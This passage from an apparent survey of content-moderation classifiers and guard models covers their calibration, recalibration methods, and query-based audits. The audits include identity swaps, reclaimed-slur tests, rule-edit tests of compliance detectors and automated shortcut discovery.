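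The rule "at least 8 features on the same token" is easy to follow, but it explains a refusal poorly. Each of the 134 features fired strongly on several categories of harm, so no combination of feature names gives a reason like "blocked because it asks about weapons". The autoencoder was also trained only on harmful prompts, so it had no examples from which to learn how a question about evading the police differs from one about a crime novel. With SafetyAnalyst, a reader can at least dispute a predicted effect, but here a reader can dispute little beyond the feature count.

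### Rules that guide a neural decision

*Rule By Example* (Clarke, Hall and colleagues, 2023), an earlier hate-speech classifier, reverses the order of rule and network. It starts from rules that people have written, each with example texts attached. One neural network encodes the comment and another encodes the examples, and training moves hateful comments closer to the examples of the rules that apply to them. The system classifies a new comment by how close it is to the examples, so it can catch a threat whose wording no rule covers. It can also show which rule those examples belong to, but the rule no longer determines the verdict. A moderator can read the rule and its examples but, as with the prototype networks that Rudin describes, cannot see why the system counted the comment as close to them.

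## Measuring whether confidence matches error

An auditor can check a classifier's confidence in the same way for a rule list and a neural network, by collecting cases with known labels and counting the errors at each level of confidence. The result matters to any platform that sets its thresholds by how bad each kind of error is. If leaving up a harmful comment is four times as bad as removing a harmless one, the best policy is to remove every comment whose probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Using the classifier's scores as these probabilities works only if about 20% of the comments that score 0.20 are harmful.

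### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor sorts verdicts into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N the total. Suppose a classifier gives 80 verdicts at a confidence of 0.95, of which 64 are right, and 20 at 0.60, of which 12 are right. Accuracy is 0.80 in the first group, a gap of 0.15, and 0.60 in the second, which leaves no gap. ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12, or 12%.

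Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group. If the first group contains 40 insults and 40 threats, and the classifier gets all the insults but only 24 of the threats right, it is slightly underconfident about insults and 35 points overconfident about threats. The group's average gap of 0.15 shows neither error. Small samples can instead inflate the measured error. With six verdicts in a group, accuracy can differ widely from confidence by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero.

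A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a classifier useful. If 1% of comments are harmful, a program that labels every comment "not harmful" with 99% confidence has an ECE of zero but detects none of the harmful comments.

### Reading a probability from a guard model

A guard model writes its verdict as text, so an auditor has to derive the probability from an earlier step. Just before the model writes the verdict, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The auditor takes the scores of the two verdict tokens, z_unsafe and z_safe, and ignores the rest:

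P(unsafe) = e^z_unsafe / (e^z_unsafe + e^z_safe) = 1/(1 + e^−(z_unsafe − z_safe)).

With scores of 7 and 4, the difference is 3 and the probability is 95%. The calculation uses only the difference, so it doesn't show how likely the model was to write something else. If "unsafe" had 20% of the total probability, "safe" 1% and other tokens the remaining 79%, the result would also be 95%.

This calculation requires grey-box access, because a written verdict doesn't contain the scores. The confidence it produces isn't necessarily calibrated. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model from Alibaba, uses the probability of the first token as the model's confidence and describes the result as calibrated, but only a comparison with labelled cases can show whether it is.

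### Nine guard models in 2024

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared confidence with accuracy for nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge), and the highest was about 28% for both. They also plotted the confidence of four models on one set of prompts, and three of the four gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. Training on log loss tends to produce such overconfidence.

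The averages combine benchmarks that aren't comparable, because some contain only harmful prompts, and ECE on those largely measures missed harm. On one of them, HarmBench, the original Llama Guard had an ECE of 68%, which suggests that it confidently classified most of the prompts as safe.

In the study, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9% on prompts that used jailbreaks, a combination that is hard to interpret. An F1 this high means that at least 86% of the verdicts were right, so overconfidence can account for at most about 13 points of the ECE. Either WildGuard was badly underconfident on many prompts that it classified correctly, or the two figures were not computed from the same verdicts.

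### Measurements from 2026

*Safety Reconstructed* compares thirteen guard models on seven benchmarks, and average ECE ranges from 8.8% to 25.8%. Five of them show the main pattern:

| Guard model | Released | Average ECE | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2024 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 2024 | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 2025 | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 2025 | 13.8% | 0.48 |
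| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 2026 | 8.8% | 0.33 |

The two guards from 2025 are worse calibrated than the two from 2024. Llama Guard 4 has a far higher log loss than Qwen3Guard despite a slightly lower ECE, so it must have assigned extreme confidence to some of its wrong answers. A program that gave every case a probability of 50% would have a log loss of 0.69, less than half that of Llama Guard 4.

It is tempting to read the drop in the best average, from 14.4% in 2024 to 8.8% in 2026, as progress. But the later study also has lower figures for guards that had not changed:

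| Benchmark | WildGuard, 2024 study | WildGuard, 2026 study | Llama Guard 3, 2024 study | Llama Guard 3, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 33.8% | 20.6% | 13.9% | 7.1% |
| ToxicChat | 19.8% | 8.0% | 14.5% | 7.7% |
| XSTest | 5.0% | 3.3% | 13.9% | 7.7% |
| BeaverTails | 23.2% | 12.7% | 32.3% | 26.6% |

Differences in set-up, such as the prompt template or how verdicts are grouped, must explain these gaps. An ECE therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated, and only comparisons within one study are safe.

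Even the ranking of guards depends on the test. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) evaluated four guards on about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of six benchmarks. The ECE was 7.6% for Aegis, 9.2% for WildGuard, 15.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8% for ShieldGemma. *Safety Reconstructed* found the opposite order for WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, though WildGuard's training data overlapped with one of Hu's benchmarks.

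Hu also tested six general-purpose language models as moderators, adding a seventh benchmark. All six were overconfident, with ECEs between 12.6% and 36.8%. A model's overall ECE can obscure large differences between harmful and benign items. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones, because it confidently flagged almost everything. OLMo 2 7B had one of the two lowest ECEs but missed 54% of the harmful items. When Hu asked the models to state their confidence from 1 to 10, the stated numbers were better calibrated than the token probabilities but worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

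Newer designs differ more from one another than the guards of 2024 did. LLaDA-Guard, the best calibrated model in *Safety Reconstructed*, hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can predict them, first with the label "unsafe" in view and then with "safe". Its score is the difference between the two log-probabilities, not the probability of a verdict token. ResponseGuard computes its verdict in a single pass and writes no text. Each model's developers measured its ECE themselves. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for ResponseGuard, though on different benchmarks.

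The same paper documents a problem with guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict. The reasoning all but settles the answer before the guard reaches the verdict token. In the comparison, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1, so an operator had almost no room to adjust the threshold. At a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of benign cases, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a similar effect in models that answer questions about images, where reasoning usually made the probability of an answer a worse guide to its accuracy. Agreement among several sampled answers became a better guide, but a platform would have to run the model several times for each case.

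### Recalibrating a score

Developers can often correct a miscalibrated score without retraining the classifier. Platt scaling takes the classifier's raw score s, before its conversion to a probability, and fits two numbers, a and b:

P = 1/(1 + e^−(a·s + b)).

The developer sets aside labelled cases not used in training, finds the values of a and b that minimize log loss on those cases, and uses the formula with these values for all later cases. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, the probability for a score of 3 falls from 95% to 62%. The probability for a score of 1 falls from 73% to 38%, which reverses the verdict if the threshold is 50%.

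*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) applied Platt scaling to a score that estimates whether a language model's answer is correct. The score was underconfident, partly because its training had given correct answers less weight. Platt scaling's constant term, b, can correct that kind of bias. Expected calibration error (ECE) dropped from 22% to 0.6% after scaling. The task was question answering, so harm classifiers may not improve as much.

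Temperature scaling fits only one number, a temperature T, and divides every score by it. The developer again chooses the value that gives the lowest log loss on labelled cases. In Hu's experiment, the best temperature for Llama 3.1 8B was about 9. Dividing by 9 reduces a difference of 4.6 between the model's two token scores to 0.51, which lowers its confidence from 99% to 62%. Every verdict at a threshold of 50% stays the same, as with the rescaled weights in the football example.

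Contextual calibration needs no labelled cases. The developer gives the guard an input without content, such as a single space, and records the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". An unbiased guard would presumably not lean strongly either way, so the developer treats any leaning as bias and corrects for it by dividing the probabilities for real prompts by the recorded ones. For a space, Llama Guard gives "safe" a probability of 75.5% and "unsafe" 24.5%. If a real prompt has a 40% probability of being unsafe, the division gives 0.40/0.245 = 1.63 for "unsafe" and 0.60/0.755 = 0.79 for "safe". Rescaled to add up to 1, these give a 67% probability that the prompt is unsafe. The correction has changed the verdict from "safe" to "unsafe", so an auditor has to treat the corrected guard as a different classifier.

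The table compares some of the measured effects.

| Method and model | Test cases | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, Mistral 7B | Same benchmarks as for fitting, other items | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Temperature, Llama 3.1 8B | Same benchmarks as for fitting, other items | 36.8% | 11.8% |
| Temperature, Llama Guard | Four response benchmarks | 22.7% | 19.4% |
| Temperature, MD-Judge | Four response benchmarks | 11.4% | 14.5% |
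| Contextual, Llama Guard 2 | Seven prompt benchmarks | 22.9% | 20.0% |
| Contextual, WildGuard | Seven prompt benchmarks | 14.4% | 24.1% |

The first two rows come from Hu, who fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half. Across all six general-purpose models, ECE fell to between a third and a sixth of its original value. The other rows come from Liu and colleagues, who fitted their temperatures on XSTest and tested them on other benchmarks, since a developer may have no labelled cases from the setting where the classifier will be used. The gains on those benchmarks were small, and MD-Judge's calibration became worse. Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but only from 29.1% to 27.4% on BeaverTails.

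Contextual calibration can go wrong, as it did with WildGuard. Given only a space as input, WildGuard gives "safe" a probability of 99.5%, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.995/0.005, or 199. Any prompt whose original probability of "unsafe" was above 0.5% then counts as unsafe. ECE fell to 0.1% on HarmBench, where flagging everything is correct, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on the OpenAI Moderation set, which has both safe and unsafe prompts.

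Some developers address calibration during training instead. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guards to score paraphrases consistently also improved their calibration. *UniGuard* (2026) adds a training loss term that compares the guard's confidence on one version of a case with the average probability it gives the correct label across other versions.

Recalibration doesn't make a classifier's confidence better at separating its mistakes from its correct answers. If a platform sends the least confident half of its cases to human reviewers, the benefit depends on the order of the scores, which temperature scaling doesn't change. In Hu's experiment, removing the least confident half reduced the error rate on the remaining cases from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo 2. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety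 Guarantees* (2026) describes a gate that selects the cases an interpretable model can handle. Recalibration cut the gate's ECE from 18% to 6%, but changed the share of cases it passed on by at most 2.5 percentage points.

### The confidence of a rule

A rule has no score, so we have to estimate its confidence from how often it has been right. Suppose a rule flagged 40 comments in a test set and was right about 38 of them, or 95%. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be quite different. A rule with a true accuracy of 83% would get 38 or more right in about 2.5% of samples this size, and one with a true accuracy of 99.4% would get 38 or fewer right about equally often. The values between these two form the 95% confidence interval. With 380 right out of 400, the interval narrows to about 92% to 97%.

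The calculation assumes that someone chose the rule before looking at the 40 comments, but rule learners try many candidates and keep the ones that score well. Suppose a program tries 1,000 rules, each covering 40 comments and each with a true accuracy of 80%. Each rule has a 0.8% chance of getting at least 38 comments right, so on average eight of the 1,000 will do so by luck. The program would keep those eight and report an accuracy of at least 95% for each, with an interval that excludes the true 80%.

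An auditor can correct for the search by allowing for 1,000 tries, which lowers the bottom of the interval for 38 out of 40 from 0.83 to about 0.67. Counting again on fresh cases is simpler. AutoSpec's rules for household robots did worse on held-out traces than on the traces used to revise them. CLIPPER computes each rule's confidence on the same training set that supplied the rule's examples, so those numbers probably need the same check.

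### Interpretable models can be miscalibrated

A rule list can be easy to read and still be poorly calibrated. If each rule's confidence is set to its accuracy on the training data, the two match trivially for every group of verdicts, and ECE on that data is zero, even for the eight rules that did well by chance. The list will still be overconfident on new data.

Weighted sums can produce probabilities that are too high even without a search. Suppose that 90% of comments containing "broken" are harmful, as are 90% of those containing "legs", and that a developer gives each word a weight equal to its log-odds, ln 9 or about 2.2. If harmful and harmless comments are equally common and the two words always occur together, the second word adds no information. The model still adds its weight, and the total of 4.4 corresponds to a probability of 98.8% instead of 90%. A reader could check every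 step of this sum and still miss the mistake, because the sum doesn't show that the words always occur together.

Fitting all the weights together by logistic regression avoids this double counting. But Wu and colleagues derived an infinite log loss for such a weighted sum when the labels are noisy, there are more features than examples, and training runs to convergence. A classifier with a weight for every run of characters, like the one for Bangla prompts, could meet these conditions. Liu and colleagues, Hu, and *Safety Reconstructed* tested only language models, so their figures cannot show whether interpretable harm classifiers do better in practice.

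Rule lists do have one practical advantage, which is that the rules already sort comments into groups. A list of five rules makes six groups, counting the default, so an auditor can label 400 fresh cases from each and estimate the list's accuracy on that group to within about five percentage points. With a network, the auditor has to choose the groups, and one group may combine very different kinds of comment, like the insults and threats above.

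### Reasons and new data

A guard can be well calibrated while relying on the wrong evidence. Suppose 90% of the replies to unsafe prompts in a test set are themselves unsafe. A guard that ignored the reply and gave 90% whenever the prompt was unsafe would be perfectly calibrated on those cases. Real guards do this to some extent. Liu and colleagues replaced chatbot replies with a single space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank replies an average 63% probability of being safe after safe prompts, but only 16% after unsafe ones. *Safety Reconstructed* paired each of 250 safe replies once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. The share that Qwen3Guard judged unsafe was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts. Finding this problem requires altered inputs like these, because ECE is calculated only from the scores and labels.

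Calibration, like precision, depends on how common harm is. In benchmarks such as Hu's, half the cases are harmful. If a guard is perfectly calibrated on one of them, 90% of the cases it scores 0.90 are harmful, which is odds of 9 to 1. On a platform where only 1% of traffic is harmful and the cases are otherwise similar, the odds fall to 9 to 99, so only about 8% of the cases that score 0.90 are harmful. An operator who knows the true rate of harm can correct the scores with the same arithmetic.

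No simple formula corrects for a change in the content itself. When Liu and colleagues grouped responses by the chatbot that wrote them, Llama Guard 2's ECE ranged from 5.8% on Qwen's responses to 39.4% on Zephyr's, though some of the groups were small.

Conformal methods offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on calibrated probabilities, but new data can weaken it too. *ConformalGuard* (2026) uses one to filter phishing and spam. The filter compares a new email's score with those of a set of legitimate emails, and blocks the email if, say, no more than 1% of the set look as suspicious. As long as new legitimate mail resembles the set, the filter blocks at most 1% of it on average. If the probability of any given kind of email differs by up to 5 percentage points between the two, the bound rises to 6%. Monitoring can warn of such a change, but the operator then needs new calibration data or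 a method that adapts.

### When annotators disagree

All these measurements treat the label as the truth. If 70% of raters would call a comment toxic, majority rule labels it "toxic". A model that always gives such comments a score of 99% is almost perfectly calibrated against the labels, but its score is 29 points higher than the share of raters who would call them toxic. An auditor has to decide whether the score should predict the label or that share before calling the model miscalibrated.

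Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, compared a model's probabilities with the share of raters who called each comment toxic. The test used 142,658 online comments and a cheap commercial model, called "System One" in the paper, that returns probabilities instead of text. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 33% on a random sample of the comments. Where it gave a probability of 0.97 that a comment was toxic, only 49% of raters agreed on average. Recalibrating the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never reverses their order, still left an ECE of 13%.

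A platform might want to send the comments that divide people to human reviewers. The commercial model's confidence did not help identify these comments, with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Yadav reports 0.70 for the confidence of a logistic regression over words and two-word phrases, trained on the same collection of comments. The commercial model reached 0.75 when Yadav instead measured the uncertainty in its answers to six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult or a threat. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the advantage over plain confidence shrank to 0.61 against 0.56. Plain confidence was better for keeping down the expected cost of wrong automatic decisions.

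Better calibration cannot settle how a divisive comment should be labelled. Yadav notes that when raters split evenly, the 50% reflects a conflict of values, not an even chance that removal is objectively wrong. Rules have the same problem, because a rule that agreed with one panel of labellers in 38 of 40 cases might have agreed with a different panel in only 30.

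## Testing classifiers from outside

An auditor with only query access can learn a good deal by changing one thing in the input and checking whether the verdict changes. Liu and colleagues did this by giving guard models blank replies.

### Functional tests and identity swaps

A functional test checks one ability at a time, using short cases whose correct label few people would dispute. To test how a classifier handles quotation, someone might write twenty comments such as "He wrote that the referee should have his legs broken, which is vile" and count how many it wrongly flags. A benchmark average can hide this kind of failure. If 2% of a benchmark's comments quote a threat in order to condemn it, a classifier that gets all of them wrong can still be 98% accurate.

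HateCheck, a test suite by Röttger and colleagues, applies this method to hate speech. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) summarise its findings in *Lost in Moderation*. Freely available models had trouble with counter speech and reclaimed slurs (those that members of the targeted group use among themselves), and their errors varied with the group being discussed. Perspective, a comment-scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, had fewer of these problems but still struggled with counter speech, negation and reclaimed slurs. The suite did not cover dialects or implicit hate, which demeans a group without using slurs.

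Research before HateCheck had shown that classifiers flag neutral sentences just because they mention a group, such as women. Training data is one cause. In one dataset of hateful tweets, a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets, and a single author wrote 90% of the racist ones. A model trained on those tweets may learn one person's usual topics and phrases instead of what makes a tweet sexist or racist.

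An identity swap, like the one Ranjbar and colleagues used, directly tests whether a classifier's score depends on the group named. If the score for "I had lunch with my Christian neighbour" rises when "Muslim" replaces "Christian", the swap caused the rise. Comparing false-alarm rates on real posts about Christians and Muslims is less conclusive, because one set of posts may have worse labels or more borderline cases. However, the swap must leave the correct label unchanged. Exchanging "black" and "white" in a sentence about slavery alters the meaning, so a different score might be justified. Hartmann and colleagues therefore wrote 34 pairs of neutral sentences, with several terms for each group.

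### Audits of moderation services

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial services in 2024, using four public datasets. The table shows their results for two of the datasets, in which about half the texts were hateful. The hate was mostly explicit in one and mostly implicit in the other.

| Service | Explicit: false alarms | Explicit: missed | Implicit: false alarms | Implicit: missed |
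|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |

All five services missed a larger share of the implicit hate than of the explicit hate. Google's service missed little explicit hate because it flagged comments too readily, including most of the harmless ones. On another dataset, it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful.

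Some of these errors come from the threshold rather than the model's ranking. On a third dataset, made up largely of machine-written implicit hate, Perspective had an AUROC of 0.83 but missed 75% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the others. Platforms that use these services choose their own thresholds, so the error rates in the table, measured at the auditors' settings, may not match those on any particular website.

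Hartmann and colleagues also report that the services often rely on identity terms such as "black". They investigated this with swaps and with SHAP, one of the attribution methods covered by Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorems. The swaps provide more direct evidence and take less time, since the SHAP analyses of Perspective and Microsoft's service took two weeks of continuous requests.

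In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) examined reclaimed slurs more closely. They tested four moderation systems (OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), four general-purpose language models and Perspective on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the community concerned had labelled each post. None of the systems reliably agreed with the community's judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The systems built for moderation had no clear advantage over the general-purpose models.

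Part of this disagreement may come from the set-up. The annotators had to assume the author belonged to the group, but a guard that receives only the post lacks this information. Chance and Chang also had to translate each system's output into "reclaimed" or "derogatory". They counted any "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard 3 as "derogatory", even though sexual content or a threat in the same post might have triggered it.

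Chance and Chang's audit also examines whether verdicts follow the written policy. Llama Guard 3's policy prohibits content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race, and they argue that reclaimed use within a group neither demeans nor dehumanises. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt affected only systems that take their policy from the prompt, and it changed those systems' written justifications more than their verdicts.

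*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that a query audit comparing groups requires many queries per group, and that the queries must resemble what users actually send. With 200 harmless posts about each of two groups and false-alarm rates near 10%, chance alone can easily produce a gap of five percentage points between them. The paper proposes that several auditors pool their results.

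If a platform shares its logs, the auditor can use real traffic instead. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) describes an audit of a system that moderates text and images together. The audit compares error rates across language groups using only the logged decisions and a label for each item. Locating the source of a difference requires more access, because the auditor also needs the features that the system computes before combining text and images.

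An audit can go out of date without notice, because the company may change the model behind a service. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their main experiments after about three months and got consistent results. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes AI Watchman, a 2025 study that tracks over time which requests language models refuse and has detected unannounced policy changes.

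### Editing the rule instead of the text

If a classifier takes its policy as an input, an auditor can test it by changing the policy and keeping the case the same. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* with detectors that check whether a described situation violates a written rule. In their example, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company has kept it for 400. A detector that correctly flags the violation still flags the case after someone deletes the rule or replaces it with an unrelated one. Sadhu and colleagues call this rule blindness.

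They worked mainly with OmniCompliance, a collection of cases from 20 domains, including privacy law, financial regulation and the content policies of Reddit and X. They built a simple linear probe so that repeated tests would take little compute. They averaged a language model's activations over compliant cases and over violations, then used the differences between the two averages as the probe's weights. Ten pairs of cases were enough to find good weights.

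Sadhu and colleagues then edited the input in several ways, building the probe afresh each time.

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scenario and correct rule | 0.952 |
| Scenario alone | 0.955 |
| Scenario and another rule from the same domain | 0.955 |
| Scenario and a rule from a different domain | 0.955 |
| Correct rule alone | 0.563 |

Deleting the rule did not significantly lower the score in any of the 20 domains. (The scores look somewhat better than they are. The probe uses whichever layer of the language model works best on a validation set, and even random weights average 0.714 after such a search.)

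This result could come from the benchmark. If the violations in OmniCompliance sound like violations under any rule, a detector can score well without the rule, and that score doesn't prove it would ignore a rule that changed the answer. A fair test needs cases where the correct answer depends on the rule.

### Crossing two rules with two scenarios

One remedy is to test each scenario twice, once with a strict rule and once with a permissive one. Sadhu and colleagues built 208 such pairs and found that the design is flawed, because a detector can get every case right by recognising whether the rule sounds strict, without using the scenario.

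They therefore paired each of two rules with each of two scenarios. In one example, a bank may run simplified checks on a dormant account if the account's balance is below a limit. The bank has run these checks on two accounts, each holding $2,500.

| Rule | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of $1,000 for retail, $5,000 for institutional | Violation | Compliant |
| Limit of $5,000 for retail, $1,000 for institutional | Compliant | Violation |

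In each group of four cases, each rule appears once with each answer, and so does each scenario. To get all four cases right, a detector has to identify the type of account, find the limit for that type in the rule and compare that limit with the balance. The full test has 200 such groups.

The design made a large difference. Logistic probes on the same language model had an AUROC of 0.874 when trained and tested on the strict-or-permissive pairs, but 0.507 when trained and tested on the crossed cases.

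| Detector | Receives the rule? | AUROC | All four cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Yes | 0.500 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | No | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard (LPG) | Yes | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Best probe trained on crossed cases | Yes | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Language model, immediate verdict | Yes | 0.507 | 0% |
| Same language model, reasoning first | Yes | 0.849 | 74.4% |

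Several detectors got all four cases right less often than the roughly 6% expected from coin flips. A detector that ignores the rule can score this low because it gives a scenario the same verdict under both rules. That verdict is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so the detector always gets exactly two of the four cases right.

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard apply fixed categories of harm and never receive the rule, so they could not have passed. Their scores show that they are unsuitable for checking a custom policy, but do not measure how well a guard uses a policy it receives. LPG is the informative case because its developers designed it to apply whatever policy the operator supplies.

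Sadhu and colleagues tested LPG further on 200 violations from the crossed set, giving it a list of the violated rule and four irrelevant ones. LPG flagged 182 of the 200. They then edited the list and counted how many of those 182 verdicts changed to "safe".

| Edit to the list of rules | Verdicts that changed to "safe" |
|---|---|
| Delete the violated rule | 44.5% |
| Replace it with the version that permits the conduct | 7.1% |
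| Add more irrelevant rules | 2.7% |

After the replacement, the conduct was allowed, so all 182 verdicts should have changed, but only 13 did. Yet LPG correctly cited the violated rule's position in the list 91% to 95% of the time. An auditor who checked only the citations would have concluded that the guard was applying the policy.

Deleting the rule reversed nearly half of LPG's verdicts, which complicates Sadhu and colleagues' broader claim that removing it changes nothing. LPG may match topics, which would fit both the deletion and replacement results. It would find the rule about dormant accounts when the case concerns a dormant account, and be less likely to flag the case when no rule covers that subject. The permissive version covers the same subject in almost the same words, with only the limits swapped. That makes the replacement a demanding test, and a guard might respond better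 to a policy change that alters more of the wording. All the crossed cases also depend on comparing numbers, which content policies seldom require.

The general-purpose language model did much better when it reasoned step by step before giving its verdict. Sadhu and colleagues tested this on only 40 groups of four, with one prompt. The reported 74.4% fits 29 successes out of 39, so one group probably dropped out. They conclude that the test is solvable and do not claim that reasoning is always necessary or sufficient. They did not test OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which work in a similar way. The calibration studies found that reasoning first can also make a guard's scores less useful for setting thresholds.

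### When counting words is enough

Sadhu and colleagues also checked whether benchmarks for compliance detectors require any understanding of the rule. They trained a simple model on word counts, giving rarer words more weight, and judged that it could solve four of the seven public benchmarks. Its AUROC was 0.98 on DynaBench, 0.96 on AIReg-Bench and about 0.90 on SafePyramid and OmniCompliance.

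The shortcuts differ between benchmarks. On SafePyramid, the words of the rule alone predict most of the labels, while the words of the conversation predict nothing. On AIReg-Bench, the documents' style reveals the labels, even though human experts supplied them. On OmniCompliance, a probe built to tell positive film reviews from negative ones had an average AUROC of 0.914, presumably because descriptions of violations sound negative. Two of seven ordinary safety benchmarks, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF, had a similar weakness.

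A test set can contain a shortcut that a particular model does not use. The word-count model reached 0.98 on DynaBench after training on other parts of the same test set, but it performed close to chance when Sadhu and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's official training data. Still, a benchmark that word counts can solve cannot show that a more complex model does anything more sophisticated, so an auditor should ask for the word-count score alongside the model's.

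Word counts also matched the probe on average on unfamiliar data. Sadhu and colleagues took eleven datasets, four on compliance and seven on safety, built the probe on ten and tested it on the one left out. Average AUROC was 0.728 for both methods, but results varied widely by dataset. The probe scored 0.783 against 0.523 for word counts on OmniCompliance, and 0.549 against 0.865 on a set of legal questions. On the seven safety datasets, it averaged 0.718 against 0.693. Like the Bangla classifier, a word-count model is too long to read in full, but a person can trace any of its verdicts to particular words. The probe's opaque features don't allow this, and on these datasets they brought little gain on average.

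Thresholds transferred less well than rankings. When the probe moved from one OmniCompliance domain to another, its average AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943. Sadhu and colleagues then set a threshold that gave 5% false alarms in one domain and applied it to the others. The median false-alarm rate was 7%, but in the worst 5% of transfers it was at least 26%. Existing guards instead flagged too few cases. Qwen3Guard ranked the compliance cases well, with an AUROC of 0.908, but its F1 at its normal threshold was only 0.16. A new threshold, chosen on labelled compliance cases, raised its F1 to 0.80.

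### Finding a shortcut and testing it

Before using identity swaps or rule edits, an auditor must guess what the classifier relies on. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this step. It gives a language model batches of training comments without their labels and prompts it for surface patterns that might act as shortcuts, such as "contains the word *gay*". The model writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, much as CLIPPER's language model writes its rules.

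The program then uses an odds ratio to measure the statistical link between each pattern and the labels. If 30 of 100 comments with the pattern are toxic, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If 10 of 100 comments without it are toxic, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11, and the odds ratio is about 3.9. The program keeps a pattern only if the link also appears in a separate part of the data.

A classifier may not use every link between a pattern and a label in the data, so the program first looks at comments where the pattern is present but the label contradicts it, such as harmless comments containing "gay". It checks whether the classifier wrongly flags these more often than comparable comments without the pattern. For the patterns that remain, another language model removes the pattern with a minimal edit, such as changing "My gay cousin runs the bakery" to "My cousin runs the bakery". Code confirms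 that the pattern is gone, and a third language model checks that the edit has not changed the correct label. The program then measures how far the edit lowers the classifier's probability of "toxic". A drop from 40% to 8%, for example, is 32 percentage points. The program confirms a shortcut if the average drop over many such pairs is large enough and unlikely to be due to chance.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on two neural networks, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to detect toxic online comments. The program found ten patterns, six of which contained identity terms. The others included derogatory language, interjections and frequent use of "you". Both networks relied on all ten when the edits removed co-occurring patterns together. When each edit had to leave the other patterns in place, BERT still relied on nine of the ten. A simpler search for the single words most associated with toxicity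 returned only insults and missed the identity terms.

Other tasks show why the editing step is necessary. In a task that tests whether one sentence contradicts another, a pattern with an odds ratio of 10 had no confirmed effect on either BERT or RoBERTa. Three other patterns affected BERT's predictions but not RoBERTa's, although both models were trained on the same data. In film reviews, words such as "dreadful" were strongly linked to the label, but replacing them without changing the review's meaning had almost no effect on the prediction.

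Someone still has to decide which confirmed patterns are faults. A toxicity classifier that responds to "gay" has a problem, but one that responds to derogatory language may be working correctly. In a check of 100 edits, six had changed the correct label. UNMASK also needs labelled examples and the classifier's probabilities, which is more than plain query access provides. It can find only patterns that fit into a short piece of code, which excludes most shortcuts based on topic or style. Researchers may find those more easily in a network's internal features.

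### Equally accurate models, different verdicts

A model can pass all these tests and still classify a post differently from an equally good model. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured how often this happens. They trained the same toxicity model 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 models that were about as accurate as a published reference model and ran them on posts from four datasets.

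On 34.2% of the posts, at least two of the 35 models disagreed with each other. Two models picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of the posts on average. The first figure is larger because one model differing from the rest is enough to count a post as disputed, so it tends to grow with the number of models. For a second type of toxicity model, with 16 versions, the figures were 23.9% and 6.9%.

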